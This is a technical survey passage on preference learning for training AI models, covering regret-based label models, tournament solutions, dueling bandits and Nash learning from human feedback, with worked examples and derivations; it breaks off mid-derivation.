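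The two models make identical predictions if nothing depends on chance and both clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the task. Comparing two complete answers to one prompt meets these conditions, as long as the conversation ends there. The distinction between the models matters when the task continues after the clip.

### What the labels can reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels from the regret model are enough to find a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Labels based on partial return don't always allow this.

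For example, suppose an agent loses one point for every step it takes to reach a goal. Adding two points to every step's reward doesn't change which of two equally long clips has the higher return, or by how much. But the agent now gains a point per step, so it does best by never reaching the goal.

A second problem arises if people always choose the clip with the higher return. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option worth nothing and a gamble that wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking, but it would not be if the prize were 9. In both cases, these people prefer a clip of a win to a clip of the safe option, and the safe option to a loss, so their labels are the same whether or not the agent should gamble. Under the regret model, the labels would differ, because people would favour whichever decision was better on average.

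### The delivery study

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the run. Each move subtracts one point on ordinary road and two on brick, while coins add a point and roadblocks subtract one. The instructions presented the points as dollars.

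After playing the game, each participant judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. The researchers excluded 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 50 people and 1,812 labels.

The table shows each model's average loss, calculated as in Bradley–Terry training, on held-out labels. Lower is better.

| Model | Loss |
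|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Separate weights for return, V(start) and V(end) | 0.548 |

The regret model fits modestly better. Based on the losses, it typically gives the recorded choice a probability of 56%, compared with 54% for the partial return model. The gap looks smaller because participants could also answer "same", and no model can score better than a coin toss on those labels.

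The last model in the table estimates a weight for each component. With the weight on return scaled to 1, the weight on V(end) is 0.94 and the weight on V(start) is −0.53. The regret model sets these two weights to 1 and −1, and the partial-return model sets both to zero. Participants therefore cared about where a clip ended almost as much as about the reward within it, but they adjusted for the starting position only about half as much as they would under the regret model.

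The researchers also used the labels to learn reward functions, computed the best policy for each, and scored it under the game's true rewards, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an optimal one gets 1. With about 180 labels or more, both models always produced policies that scored above 0.9, and the regret model's policies nearly always scored slightly higher. With 18 to 90 labels, the regret model's policies passed 0.9 more often.

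These results include a second batch of labels that the researchers collected to help the partial-return model. With only the 1,437 labels from the first batch, the partial-return model scored −12.7, while the regret model scored 0.999. In that batch, both clips in a pair contained the same number of moves before the run ended, so the partial-return model could not learn from the labels whether an extra move was good or bad. Adding clips that ended early solved the problem. The size of the regret model's advantage therefore depends heavily on which clips people compare.

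The remaining participants had shown that they understood the game, and they knew its rewards. Both facts favour a model that assumes people can recognise good decisions. But Knox and colleagues designed the game so that the best route would be hard to work out from most positions.

The regret model is also slower to train, because V depends on the reward function that the algorithm is still learning. Solving the game again after every update would take a lot of computation, so Knox and colleagues prepared 70 policies in advance and counted how many coins, brick squares and so on each would encounter from each position. For any candidate rewards, they could then quickly calculate what each policy would earn and use the best result to estimate V. They didn't test whether this works for tasks that require large neural networks.

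### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most training still assumes partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people's labels reflect regret instead. The training algorithm fits a number to each action so that the sums over clips explain the labels. If the labels reflect regret, these numbers estimate the optimal advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which is zero for the best action in each situation and negative for every other action. The algorithm then uses them as rewards.

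This mistake is harmless when the numbers are exact. The best achievable total is zero from every situation, and an agent gets it only by always taking a best action, so the optimal policies stay the same. Learning may be faster, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best.

The trouble comes from estimation errors. Adding a constant to every estimate doesn't change how well the estimates explain comparisons between clips of equal length, so the best action's estimate may be above or below zero. Suppose each move in a delivery game loses one point. A move towards the destination has an advantage of 0, and a move away has an advantage of −2, because the van wastes that move and the one back. If every estimate is 1.5 too high, moving away and back scores −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 point, so the van does best by going back and forth forever. If the estimates are too low, every extra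 move appears to lower the score, and an agent that should keep going may try to end its run early.

A developer can avoid the problem by having the agent take the action with the highest estimated advantage, without adding up future scores, because a constant error doesn't change which action ranks highest. Another remedy is to include clips that continue after the run has ended and fix the reward there at zero. In tests with simulated labels, this moved the best action's score closer to zero, though not all the way.

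Knox and colleagues compared using the estimates as advantages with using them as rewards in 1,080 runs on small grids. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which use did better from whether the agent could gain by going in circles and whether the best policy ends the episode.

"Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward" suggests that the same mistake may explain why standard training works for chatbots. Developers typically train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply, ignoring later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since a reply can affect the rest of the conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already takes later turns into account, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The training code is the same either way. The difference would matter if a developer added up scores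 over a whole conversation, because a constant error in the scores could then encourage the chatbot to prolong the conversation or cut it short. However, the evidence that people judge by regret comes from studies in which they compared a van's movements on a grid, and none of these studies tested chatbot replies.

### When people do not know the best behaviour

The regret model assumes that people can tell how good a decision was compared with the best alternative. This assumption is doubtful for tasks that people can't do well themselves, and developers often want AI systems to do such tasks.

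*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a person's mistaken beliefs can lead a learner to infer the wrong reward function. In its example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left is a shortcut. The person therefore prefers clips in which the robot moves left. A learner that knows there is no shortcut, and assumes the person knows this too, will conclude that the left edge is itself rewarding.

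Their alternative is the bootstrapped return:

score = return + V̂(end)

Here V̂ is the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, and it may be wrong. The algorithm learns the rewards and V̂ together. It can separate them because every step of a clip adds a reward, but V̂ counts only at the end. In the example, V̂ is high at the left edge, while the reward there stays low.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this approach recovers the person's goals under three conditions. The person's preferences over complete futures must correspond to total reward, and the person must prefer whichever clip leads to the better imagined future. The person must also imagine that the events in a clip have no permanent effect, so the proof doesn't cover someone who expects a crash to disable a car permanently.

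The method recovered the same rewards from two simulated people who shared a goal but had different beliefs about a grid of 25 squares. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing clips that end on the same square speeds up learning because V̂ then cancels out.

Bootstrapped return still works if people choose by partial return, since V̂ can be zero everywhere. If they choose by regret, it works only when their beliefs are correct. The delivery study partly supports bootstrapped return. Participants put a weight of −0.53 on V(start), which is about halfway between regret and bootstrapped return, which ignores the starting position. When Knox and colleagues trained policies with a version of bootstrapped return that used the true V instead of personal beliefs, the regret model did at least as well at every dataset size.

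*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) instead assumes that people estimate how the policy they are watching would continue, which may be easier than working out the best possible continuation. A clip's score is its return plus this estimate, with later rewards counting for less.

SP3O (Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization) trains the policy without a reward model. It cuts runs into clips, collects several votes on each pair, and estimates the difference in score between the two clips from the log-odds of the votes. It then makes the actions in the better clip more likely, while limiting how far each update can move the policy. With short clips, the votes depend more on people's guesses about the future, but long clips allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time.

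With the longest runs, SP3O beat three methods that compare whole runs in three simulated robot tasks, at least with the best of the three clip lengths tried. The labels came from a program that followed SP3O's own preference model and voted 50 times on each pair. A second experiment trained a language model to write less toxic text, but the labels came from a toxicity classifier that scored each sentence on its own. Assmus and colleagues therefore show that the algorithm can work if people choose in the assumed way, but provide no evidence that people do.

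Developers can also try to change how people choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways: showing people the quantity that a model assumes they use, training them to apply the model, and rewording the question. All three had significant effects. Showing people the quantity is impractical for most projects, because calculating a clip's regret requires the reward function the developer is trying to learn. Training and rewording can get people to judge the quality of decisions, but neither helps someone who can't tell which decision was best.

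## Sets of winners: Copeland, top cycle, uncovered set and Banks set

Even with a model that predicts every pairwise preference correctly, a developer still has to decide which response to train towards. Majority rule selects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If there isn't, we can keep majority rule and accept a set of winners instead of a single response. Voting theorists call a rule that picks such a set a tournament solution, because it uses only who beats whom, as in a tournament where every team plays every other team once.

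*Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) defines four of these rules, which pick the Copeland set, the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set. If a Condorcet winner exists, each set contains only that response, so all four rules pick blue in the five-voter example. In the three-group example, all four return A, B and C. Each response beats one rival and loses to the other, so the responses differ only in their names and margins, which tournament solutions ignore.

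### Four sets on one example

To make the sets differ, we can add a fourth response, D, to the three-group example. D is A with a spelling mistake, so everyone ranks it directly below A. Then 40% of annotators rank A≻D≻B≻C, 35% rank B≻C≻A≻D, and 25% rank C≻A≻D≻B.

| p(row ≻ column) | A | B | C | D | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.65 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2 |
| B | 0.35 | – | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1 |
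| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | – | 0.60 | 2 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.40 | – | 1 |

One response covers another if it beats it and also beats everything that the other one beats. With that definition, the four sets are:

| Set | Which responses belong to it | Members here |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland set | Those that beat the largest number of others | A, C |
| Top cycle | The smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it | A, B, C, D |
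| Uncovered set | Those that no other response covers | A, B, C |
| Banks set | Those that come first in some cycle-free group that can't grow without creating a cycle | A, B, C |

The top cycle is the most permissive of the four. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (2019) equivalently defines it as the set of responses from which a chain of wins leads to every other response. D beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so D is in the top cycle even though every annotator prefers A to D. The uncovered set excludes D because A beats D and also beats B, the only response D beats.

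To find a member of the Banks set, we can start with any response and go through the others in any order, adding each one that beats every response already chosen. The last response added is a Banks winner. Starting from B, we can add A and then nothing else, so A is in the Banks set. B and C are also in the set, because starting from C leads to B, and starting from D can lead to A and then C.

The Banks set always lies inside the uncovered set, and the two can differ only with seven or more responses. Suppose X beats three responses that form a cycle. Three further responses each beat X and a different pair from the cycle, but lose to the cycle's third member. X is uncovered because no response beats both X and all three members of the cycle. But X is not a Banks winner, because any cycle-free group led by X contains at most two members of the cycle, and one of the further responses beats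 everything in that group.

### Learning the winners from duels

Most algorithms for finding these sets come from research on dueling bandits, where the learner chooses which two options to compare next. It pays a cost, called regret, for picking poor ones. Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the usual formula for a comparison of options i and j when there is a best option b:

regret = ½ × [(p(b≻i) − ½) + (p(b≻j) − ½)]

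In the five-voter example, comparing red with green adds 0.1 to the regret, because blue beats each of them with probability 0.6. Comparing blue with itself adds none, so a learner that has found the best option can stop accumulating regret by choosing it twice. This measure makes sense when comparisons run in a live product, where users see the poor options. A developer who pays annotators for every label may care more about the total number of comparisons.

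The formula needs a Condorcet winner, and so do many algorithms, including two from 2026. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) uses the margins between all pairs to find the winner faster, and *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) uses one method both to find it and to keep regret low. Without a Condorcet winner, regret can be negative, as a referee pointed out in the NIPS reviews of *Dueling Bandits* (2016). If we treated C as the best option in the four-response example, comparing B with itself would give a regret of −0.25, because B usually beats C.

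Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, base regret on the share of rivals that an option beats. They add up how far each of the two chosen options falls short of the highest share. In the four-response example, A and C each beat two-thirds of their rivals, and B and D each beat one-third. Comparing A with C therefore gives zero regret, and comparing B with D gives a regret of two-thirds.

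Their first algorithm, Copeland Confidence Bound, keeps a range of plausible values for each preference. After t comparisons in total, of which n were between the same two options, the range is

observed share of wins ± √(α ln t / n)

where α is a constant above ½. Suppose α is 0.51, t is 1,000 and A has won 65 of 100 comparisons with B. The range runs from 0.46 to 0.84, so B could still be the majority's choice. With 130 wins out of 200, it would run from 0.52 to 0.78, which settles the pair for now.

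The algorithm first counts, optimistically, how many rivals each option could still beat given the ranges, and picks an option with the highest count. Then, pessimistically, it picks the rival most likely to beat that option, among those where the result is still open. Comparing the two gives evidence for or against the option being a winner.

To rule out an option, the learner only has to show that it loses to more rivals than a Copeland winner does. For each option, the algorithm therefore keeps a shortlist of rivals that have beaten it and tries those first. With K options and T comparisons, this reduces the bound on regret from order K² log T, as in earlier methods, to order K² + K log T. For 100 options and a million comparisons, the bounds are about 138,000 and 11,400, ignoring constants. The better bound assumes that there are few Copeland winners and that each loses to few rivals.

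For large K, the K² term dominates, so Zoghi and colleagues also propose Scalable Copeland Bandits. It draws a random rival for an option, compares the two until the winner is clear, and records a one if the option wins or a zero if it loses. The average of these scores estimates the share of rivals that the option beats. Regret grows like K log K log T, but the method can waste many comparisons on two poor options that are almost evenly matched. In simulations, it did much better than Copeland Confidence Bound with 500 options and worse with five. When there was no Condorcet winner, an algorithm that relies on one kept accumulating regret at a constant rate.

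*Dueling Bandits* (Ramamohan, Rajkumar and Agarwal, 2016) extends the approach to the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set. Its algorithm, UCB-TS, keeps an upper confidence bound on every preference and uses a different selection procedure for each set. Each procedure picks an option that could belong to the set if the optimistic bounds were true, then picks the rival most likely to show that the option does not belong. The proof covers any tournament solution whose selection procedure meets two safety conditions, one for comparing an option with itself and one for comparing two different options.

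The regret of UCB-TS is at most of order K² log T, because there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs of options and the learner may need a number of comparisons proportional to log T to settle each one. The NIPS referees noted that every experiment had fewer than 20 options, that the plots had no error bars, and that the gains over an older algorithm were slight on two of the datasets.

### How often the targets agree on search data

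Zoghi and colleagues tested whether the choice of target matters in web search data. They took 136 ways of ranking search results, drew 10,000 random subsets of each size, and computed several kinds of winner for each subset. One was the von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that wins at least half the time on average against any alternative. They counted this policy as overlapping with another target if it gave some probability to at least one of that target's winners.

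The Copeland and von Neumann winners overlapped in 99.94% of the matrices, the Borda and von Neumann winners in 77.66%, and the Copeland and Borda winners in 51.49%. When a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only Copeland winner, and the von Neumann winner puts all its probability on it. The Copeland and von Neumann winners therefore overlap with the Borda winners equally often in those matrices. The 26-point gap between their overlaps with Borda must come from matrices without a Condorcet winner, so at least 26% of the matrices had none.

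These figures may not carry over to text responses. Each ranking method sorted documents by a single feature, such as PageRank, which scores web pages by the links that point to them. A program, rather than real users, generated the clicks from experts' relevance labels, imitating someone who wants to learn about many sides of a topic. The full set of 136 methods had a Condorcet winner with either of two other standard types of simulated user. All the samples also came from one large matrix, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent samples would.

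Zoghi and colleagues found that Condorcet winners became rarer as the number of options grew, and many of their samples contained dozens of options. A prompt in a feedback dataset usually has a handful of responses, so the targets may agree more often there. The search data are more like a chatbot leaderboard, since each ranking method competes across many queries.

### Objections to using these sets as targets

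The Copeland set is sensitive to copies. Adding D, a slightly worse version of A, removed B from the Copeland set, although nobody changed their mind about A, B and C. If we add an exact copy of A instead, C beats both copies while every other response has only one win, so C becomes the only Copeland winner. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, tried three ways of counting ties in a similar example, and the response in B's position dropped out each time. They recommend the von Neumann winner partly because copies don't affect it in this way.

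A Copeland winner can also lose to a response outside the Copeland set. In the four-response example, C is in the set and B is not, yet 75% of annotators prefer B to C. Dudík and colleagues give a case with five options where the only Copeland winner is also the Borda winner, but loses to one of the other options in 75% of their comparisons. A von Neumann winner in that case assigns it zero probability.

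The larger sets avoid some of these problems but give less guidance. In the three-group example, a policy rewarded for producing any member of the set would receive the same reward for all three responses. It could then always answer with A, even though 60% of annotators prefer C to A.

The sets can also be large when there are many options. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) studies tournaments in which each pair's winner is random. It proves that the uncovered set very probably contains every option if each side's chance of winning is at least c√(log n / n), where n is the number of options and c is any constant above √2. For 1,000 options, this threshold is about 12%. Collecting one label per pair from a randomly chosen annotator produces such a tournament. With 1,000 responses, the uncovered set is unlikely to exclude anything unless some preferences are more lopsided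 than about 88% to 12%. The theorem does not apply to a prompt with ten responses, because the threshold is then above 50% and no pair can meet it.

Computation is a smaller obstacle. Dickey and Terzoglou (2026), in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness*, note that fast algorithms exist for the Copeland and uncovered sets. Deciding whether an option belongs to the Banks set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. The procedure above still finds one member quickly, and when a prompt has only a handful of responses, a computer can check every group of them.

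Ignoring margins causes more trouble in practice. A 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one, so a tiny change in one preference can change the set. Detecting a 51% majority also takes more than 10,000 labels, so the learner may use most of its labels on pairs where annotators are almost evenly split and the choice matters least. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe a version of the Copeland ranking that tolerates small margins, which limits the labels used on such pairs, but someone has to decide which margins are small enough to ignore.

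### Use in training language models

Xiao and colleagues propose training language models on majority labels, which in effect targets the Copeland set. Like the Copeland rule, their method is therefore sensitive to copies and needs many labels on close pairs. The work on human preferences that Dickey and Terzoglou cite targets the von Neumann winner instead.

The other three sets would be awkward as direct training targets. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each new response, but whether a response belongs to a set depends on all the other responses, so sampling one more can change the rewards of the rest. UCB-TS also assumes a fixed list of options, but the possible responses change with every prompt.

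A developer could still use the uncovered set as a filter, for instance to remove D before training because A covers it. Nine responses to a prompt form 36 pairs, so at 150 labels per pair the filter would need 5,400 labels for that prompt alone. A preference model could predict the majorities at much lower cost, but its errors on close pairs could cause the filter to remove good responses.

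## The von Neumann winner and Nash learning

In the three-group example, each response on its own loses to some alternative at least 60% of the time. But if a policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, no alternative beats it more than half the time. This mix is the von Neumann winner. A family of training methods called Nash learning from human feedback is designed to find it.

### A game between two policies

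For two policies π and π', let p(π≻π') be the probability that a random annotator prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π'. Suppose two players each choose a policy and want annotators to prefer their own. A von Neumann winner is a policy that wins at least half the time whatever the other player chooses. We only need to check it against single responses, because a randomising opponent gets an average of what those responses would get. In the three-group example, the mix scores:

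- Against A: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.50
- Against B: 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.50
- Against C: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.50

When three responses form a cycle, each one's share is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. Suppose B's win rate against C is 25 points above an even split, A's against B is 15 points above, and C's against A is 10 points above. Dividing each margin by the total of 50 gives A a share of 0.5, C 0.3 and B 0.2. A gets the largest share because B beats C so often that a policy with less A would lose to B. B gets the smallest share even though it is the Borda winner.

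Dudík and colleagues prove that a von Neumann winner always exists. Let v be the highest win rate that a player can guarantee:

v = max over π of min over π' of p(π≻π')

Swapping the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't change the value v, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. After the swap, the value is the lowest win rate to which the second player can hold the first. This equals 1 − v because both players have the same options and their win rates sum to one. So v = 1 − v, and v is one half. If both players use a policy that guarantees this win rate, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

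If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only von Neumann winner, so in the five-voter example the policy always answers blue. A von Neumann winner also gives no probability to clearly worse responses. For example, the mix above beats D, the misspelled copy of A, 75% of the time and gives D no probability.

Linear programming can find the von Neumann winner for a short list of responses, but a language model has too many possible responses for that. One network also has to answer every prompt, so Dudík and colleagues define the winner over whole policies. The winner may then be a random choice between several complete models. If a model can adapt its answer freely to each prompt, we can find the winner for each prompt separately.

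### Origins and axioms

Germain Kreweras proposed the von Neumann winner as a voting rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in 1984 under the name "maximal lotteries". Dudík and colleagues brought it to dueling bandits in 2015 and named it after von Neumann. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning and maximal lotteries have the same solution. They assume that indifferent annotators pick either response with equal probability, so developers need to shuffle the order of responses to cancel any bias towards the first.

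*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2016) shows that, given some technical conditions, choosing the von Neumann winner is the only rule that satisfies two axioms. One axiom says that if two separate groups of voters would choose the same mix, the combined group should choose it too. The von Neumann winner satisfies this because the combined preference function is a weighted average of the two groups' functions, so a mix that wins at least half the time in both groups also does so in the combined group.

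The other axiom concerns similar responses, meaning a set that every voter ranks next to each other. The rule should give the same result whether it considers all the responses at once or first chooses between the set and the rest, then chooses within the set. A and D form such a set, and together they get half the probability, all of which goes to A. With two exact copies of A, the copies share the 0.5 and the probabilities of B and C stay the same, whereas an extra copy changed both the Borda and the Copeland winner. No rule that picks a single winner without randomising satisfies both axioms.

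Maura-Rivero and colleagues also describe the rule as independent of irrelevant alternatives in a probabilistic sense, though this independence is limited. Removing a response that has zero probability leaves the mix a von Neumann winner. But if we remove A from the three-group example, the policy always answers B, even though C previously had a larger share than B, so the choice between B and C depends on whether A is available.

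### Why self-play goes in circles

One way to find the equilibrium is to let a policy play against itself and reinforce whatever wins. This never converges if each new policy is just the best response to the last, because the best response to A is C, to C is B, and to B is A.

Smaller steps don't solve the problem. The standard multiplicative-weights update is

new π(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(η × p(y≻π))

where η is the step size and ∝ means that we rescale the results to sum to one. Starting from equal probabilities, the average win rates are 0.517 for A, 0.533 for B and 0.45 for C. These are the Borda averages, so the first update favours B. The table follows the policy with a step size of 5.

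| Updates | A | B | C | Best reply | Win rate of best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | B | 53% |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.26 | A | 53% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.19 | A | 54% |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.13 | C | 56% |
| 15 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.70 | B | 65% |
| 18 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.29 | A | 56% |

A overtakes B on the second update because A does well against a policy that often answers B. C then rises in response to A, and B rises in response to C. After 18 updates B leads again, but the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium, KL(π*‖π), has grown from 0.07 to 0.58.

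In this example the divergence can never shrink. All three responses tie with the equilibrium policy, so the only change comes from the rescaling, and each update adds

log Σ π(y) exp(η × [p(y≻π) − ½])

A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so the terms in brackets average zero under π. Because the exponential is convex, the sum is at least 1 and its logarithm is at least zero. A smaller step size slows the policy's outward spiral but doesn't reverse it.

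### Averaging, regularisation and optimistic updates

Averaging works even though the individual policies circle. The first 18 policies in this run, including the starting point, average 0.48 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.34 for C. The best reply to that average, B, beats it only 51% of the time.

The general argument uses regret, which here is how much better the best fixed response would have done than the policies did. With a well-chosen step size, multiplicative weights keeps the average regret over T updates and n responses below √(ln n / 2T). Since each policy scores exactly one half against itself, no response's win rate against the average policy can exceed one half by more than this bound. For three responses and 10,000 updates, the bound is 0.7 percentage points. However, to use the average policy, a developer has to store every past model and pick one at random for each answer. Averaging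 the networks' weights takes less storage, but the result can behave differently from a random choice between the networks.

Regularisation changes the game itself. Each player pays a penalty of τ times the KL divergence from the reference policy π₀. Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(p(y≻π)/τ)

The penalty pulls the policy inwards, so suitable algorithms can reach this equilibrium without averaging, but it differs from the original one. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the three-group equilibrium moves to 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, and A beats it about 52% of the time. With τ = 0.01, it is about 0.51, 0.21 and 0.28, and A beats it 50.3% of the time.

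Optimistic updates instead use a prediction of the opponent's next policy. The algorithm takes a trial step using the previous win rates, then returns to its starting point and takes the real step using the win rates against the trial policy. Near the three-group equilibrium, with a step size of 5, a plain update increases the distance from the equilibrium by about 9%, while an optimistic update reduces it by about 13% once the updates settle into a steady pattern.

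### Nash-MD and self-play preference optimisation

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues introduced with Nash learning, uses regularisation in both the starting point of each update and the choice of opponent. ("MD" stands for mirror descent, a general method that includes multiplicative weights.) Each round has three steps:

1. Build an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference, so that each response's probability is proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) × π₀(y)^(ητ).
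2. Find how often each response would beat this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each response by exp(η × win rate) and rescale. The result is the new policy.

Suppose the current policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With a uniform reference policy and ητ = 0.25, the opponent gives A 70% of the time and B and C 15% each. The next policy starts from this more moderate mix.

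Munos and colleagues show that one round changes the divergence D from the regularised equilibrium as follows:

new D ≤ (1 − ητ) × old D + 2η²

The first term shrinks the error, and the second bounds the error added by taking a finite step. With a step size that falls over time, the final policy after T rounds has D at most 8/[τ²(T + 1)]. This bound is weak when τ is small. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds for τ = 0.1 and 8 million for τ = 0.01, although actual convergence may be much faster. The proof also assumes that the win rates for every response are known exactly.

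To train a language model, the algorithm samples one response from the current policy and one from the mixed opponent. A preference model estimates the probability that annotators prefer the first. The algorithm then makes the first response more likely if this probability, minus the penalty for drifting, exceeds one half, and less likely otherwise. The game can resolve cycles only if the preference model can represent them, as the General Preference Model can.

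*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy et al., 2024) removes the separate opponent. Its method, SPO, samples several responses from the current policy, compares them with each other and rewards each one by the share of comparisons it wins. A response that beats three of four others gets 0.75. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses these rewards. The same response may get a different reward later, because it is compared with responses from a policy that has changed.

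Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turn the multiplicative-weights update into a regression problem. Their method, SPPO, also samples responses and estimates each one's win rate against the current policy. It then trains the next policy to make

log [new π(y)/old π(y)] ≈ η × [win rate of y − ½]

With η = 5 and a win rate of 60%, the target is 5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.5, so the response should become about 1.65 times as likely. The one half subtracted from the win rate replaces the rescaling factor, which would take too much computation to calculate over all possible responses.

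### Faster convergence

Research in 2025 focused on getting the final policy to reach the original equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods by the number of updates each needs to reach a duality gap of δ. The gap is twice the amount by which the best reply's win rate against the policy exceeds one half, so at a gap of 0.02, no reply beats the policy more than 51% of the time.

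| Method | Updates needed, leaving out constants | Does the guarantee cover the final policy? | Is one gradient step per update enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online mirror descent | 1/δ² | No | Yes |
| SPPO | 1/δ² | No | No |
| MPO | 1/δ² | Yes | No |
| ONPO | 1/δ | No | No |
| EGPO | 1/δ | Yes | Yes |
| OMWU | log(1/δ) | Yes | Yes |

MPO and EGPO regularise the game, while ONPO and OMWU use optimistic updates. For a gap of 0.001, the expressions in the second column come to 1,000,000, 1,000 and about 7.

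The constants can be enormous, though. OMWU (optimistic multiplicative weights update) reaches its logarithmic rate only after an initial phase, and the bound on that phase's length grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest probability in the equilibrium. With 1,000 responses, that probability is at most 0.001, so the bound includes a factor of at least 10¹⁸. Chen and colleagues believe the bound is far from tight.

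A more serious limitation is that the theorem requires an equilibrium in which every response has positive probability. The three-group example has one, but adding D breaks the condition because every equilibrium then gives D zero probability. The condition also fails whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Almost every real prompt has some response that a good policy should never give, so the theorem doesn't cover typical prompts.

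In simulations with 10 responses, OMWU converged at the predicted rate, and with 100 responses and a neural network it still did better than the other methods. The regularised methods stopped improving at a level set by their penalty. SPPO, MPO and ONPO failed to converge, possibly because each update used only ten gradient steps to solve its inner problem. Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to test OMWU on a language model.

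### Experiments with trained models

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, judge every pair of summaries. They varied the weight of the reference policy in the opponent from 0, which is pure self-play, to 1, where the opponent is always the original model. The table gives each model's win rate against a standard RLHF model and against the original.

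| Weight of the reference | Against RLHF | Against the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The model with a weight of 0.125 beat every other model in the study. But win rates against RLHF rise and fall irregularly between weights of 0 and 0.5, so differences of a few points may come from chance in training. Munos and colleagues don't claim that Nash learning is better, because the RLHF model used a reward model and the others used a preference model, and the two may differ in quality.

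The judge's preferences contain at least one cycle, in which the model with a weight of 0.5 beats RLHF, RLHF beats self-play, and self-play beats the model with a weight of 0.5. Two of these win rates are 50.1%, so the cycle is probably noise. A single model beats all the others, so the results don't show that randomising between models would help.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested cycles directly, but on a much simpler task. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons per experiment. With the five voters' preferences, standard RLHF almost always answered red and SPO almost always answered blue. When they removed green, RLHF switched to blue and SPO didn't change. With a balanced cycle, SPO gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF always answered green. This shows that the methods can reach their predicted targets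 when there are three one-word answers.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to image generation, training Stable Diffusion models on pairs of images that the current model generates. The loss makes the preferred image more likely relative to a blend of the original model and the model from the previous step. They report consistent gains over earlier preference-based methods for image models. Their derivation starts from average win rates, but the final loss uses individual pairs of preferred and rejected images, so the convergence results for exact updates don't directly apply.

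### How well it serves people on average

A policy could win half its comparisons and still serve people badly, because a vote doesn't record how much each person cares. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this risk by distortion, the highest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility.

They assume that each annotator has their own Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1. An annotator with utilities u and v for two responses prefers the first with probability logistic(k(u − v)), where a larger k means more consistent choices. We can bound the distortion of the von Neumann winner in two steps. First, the shape of the logistic curve implies that

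logistic(k(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (k/4) × u − c × v, where c = logistic(k) − ½

This holds because the curve is never steeper than k/4, and its drop below one half for a negative difference is at least c times the size of that difference. Second, take the average over annotators and over the von Neumann winner's responses. The left side becomes its win rate minus one half, which is never negative. So for any alternative,

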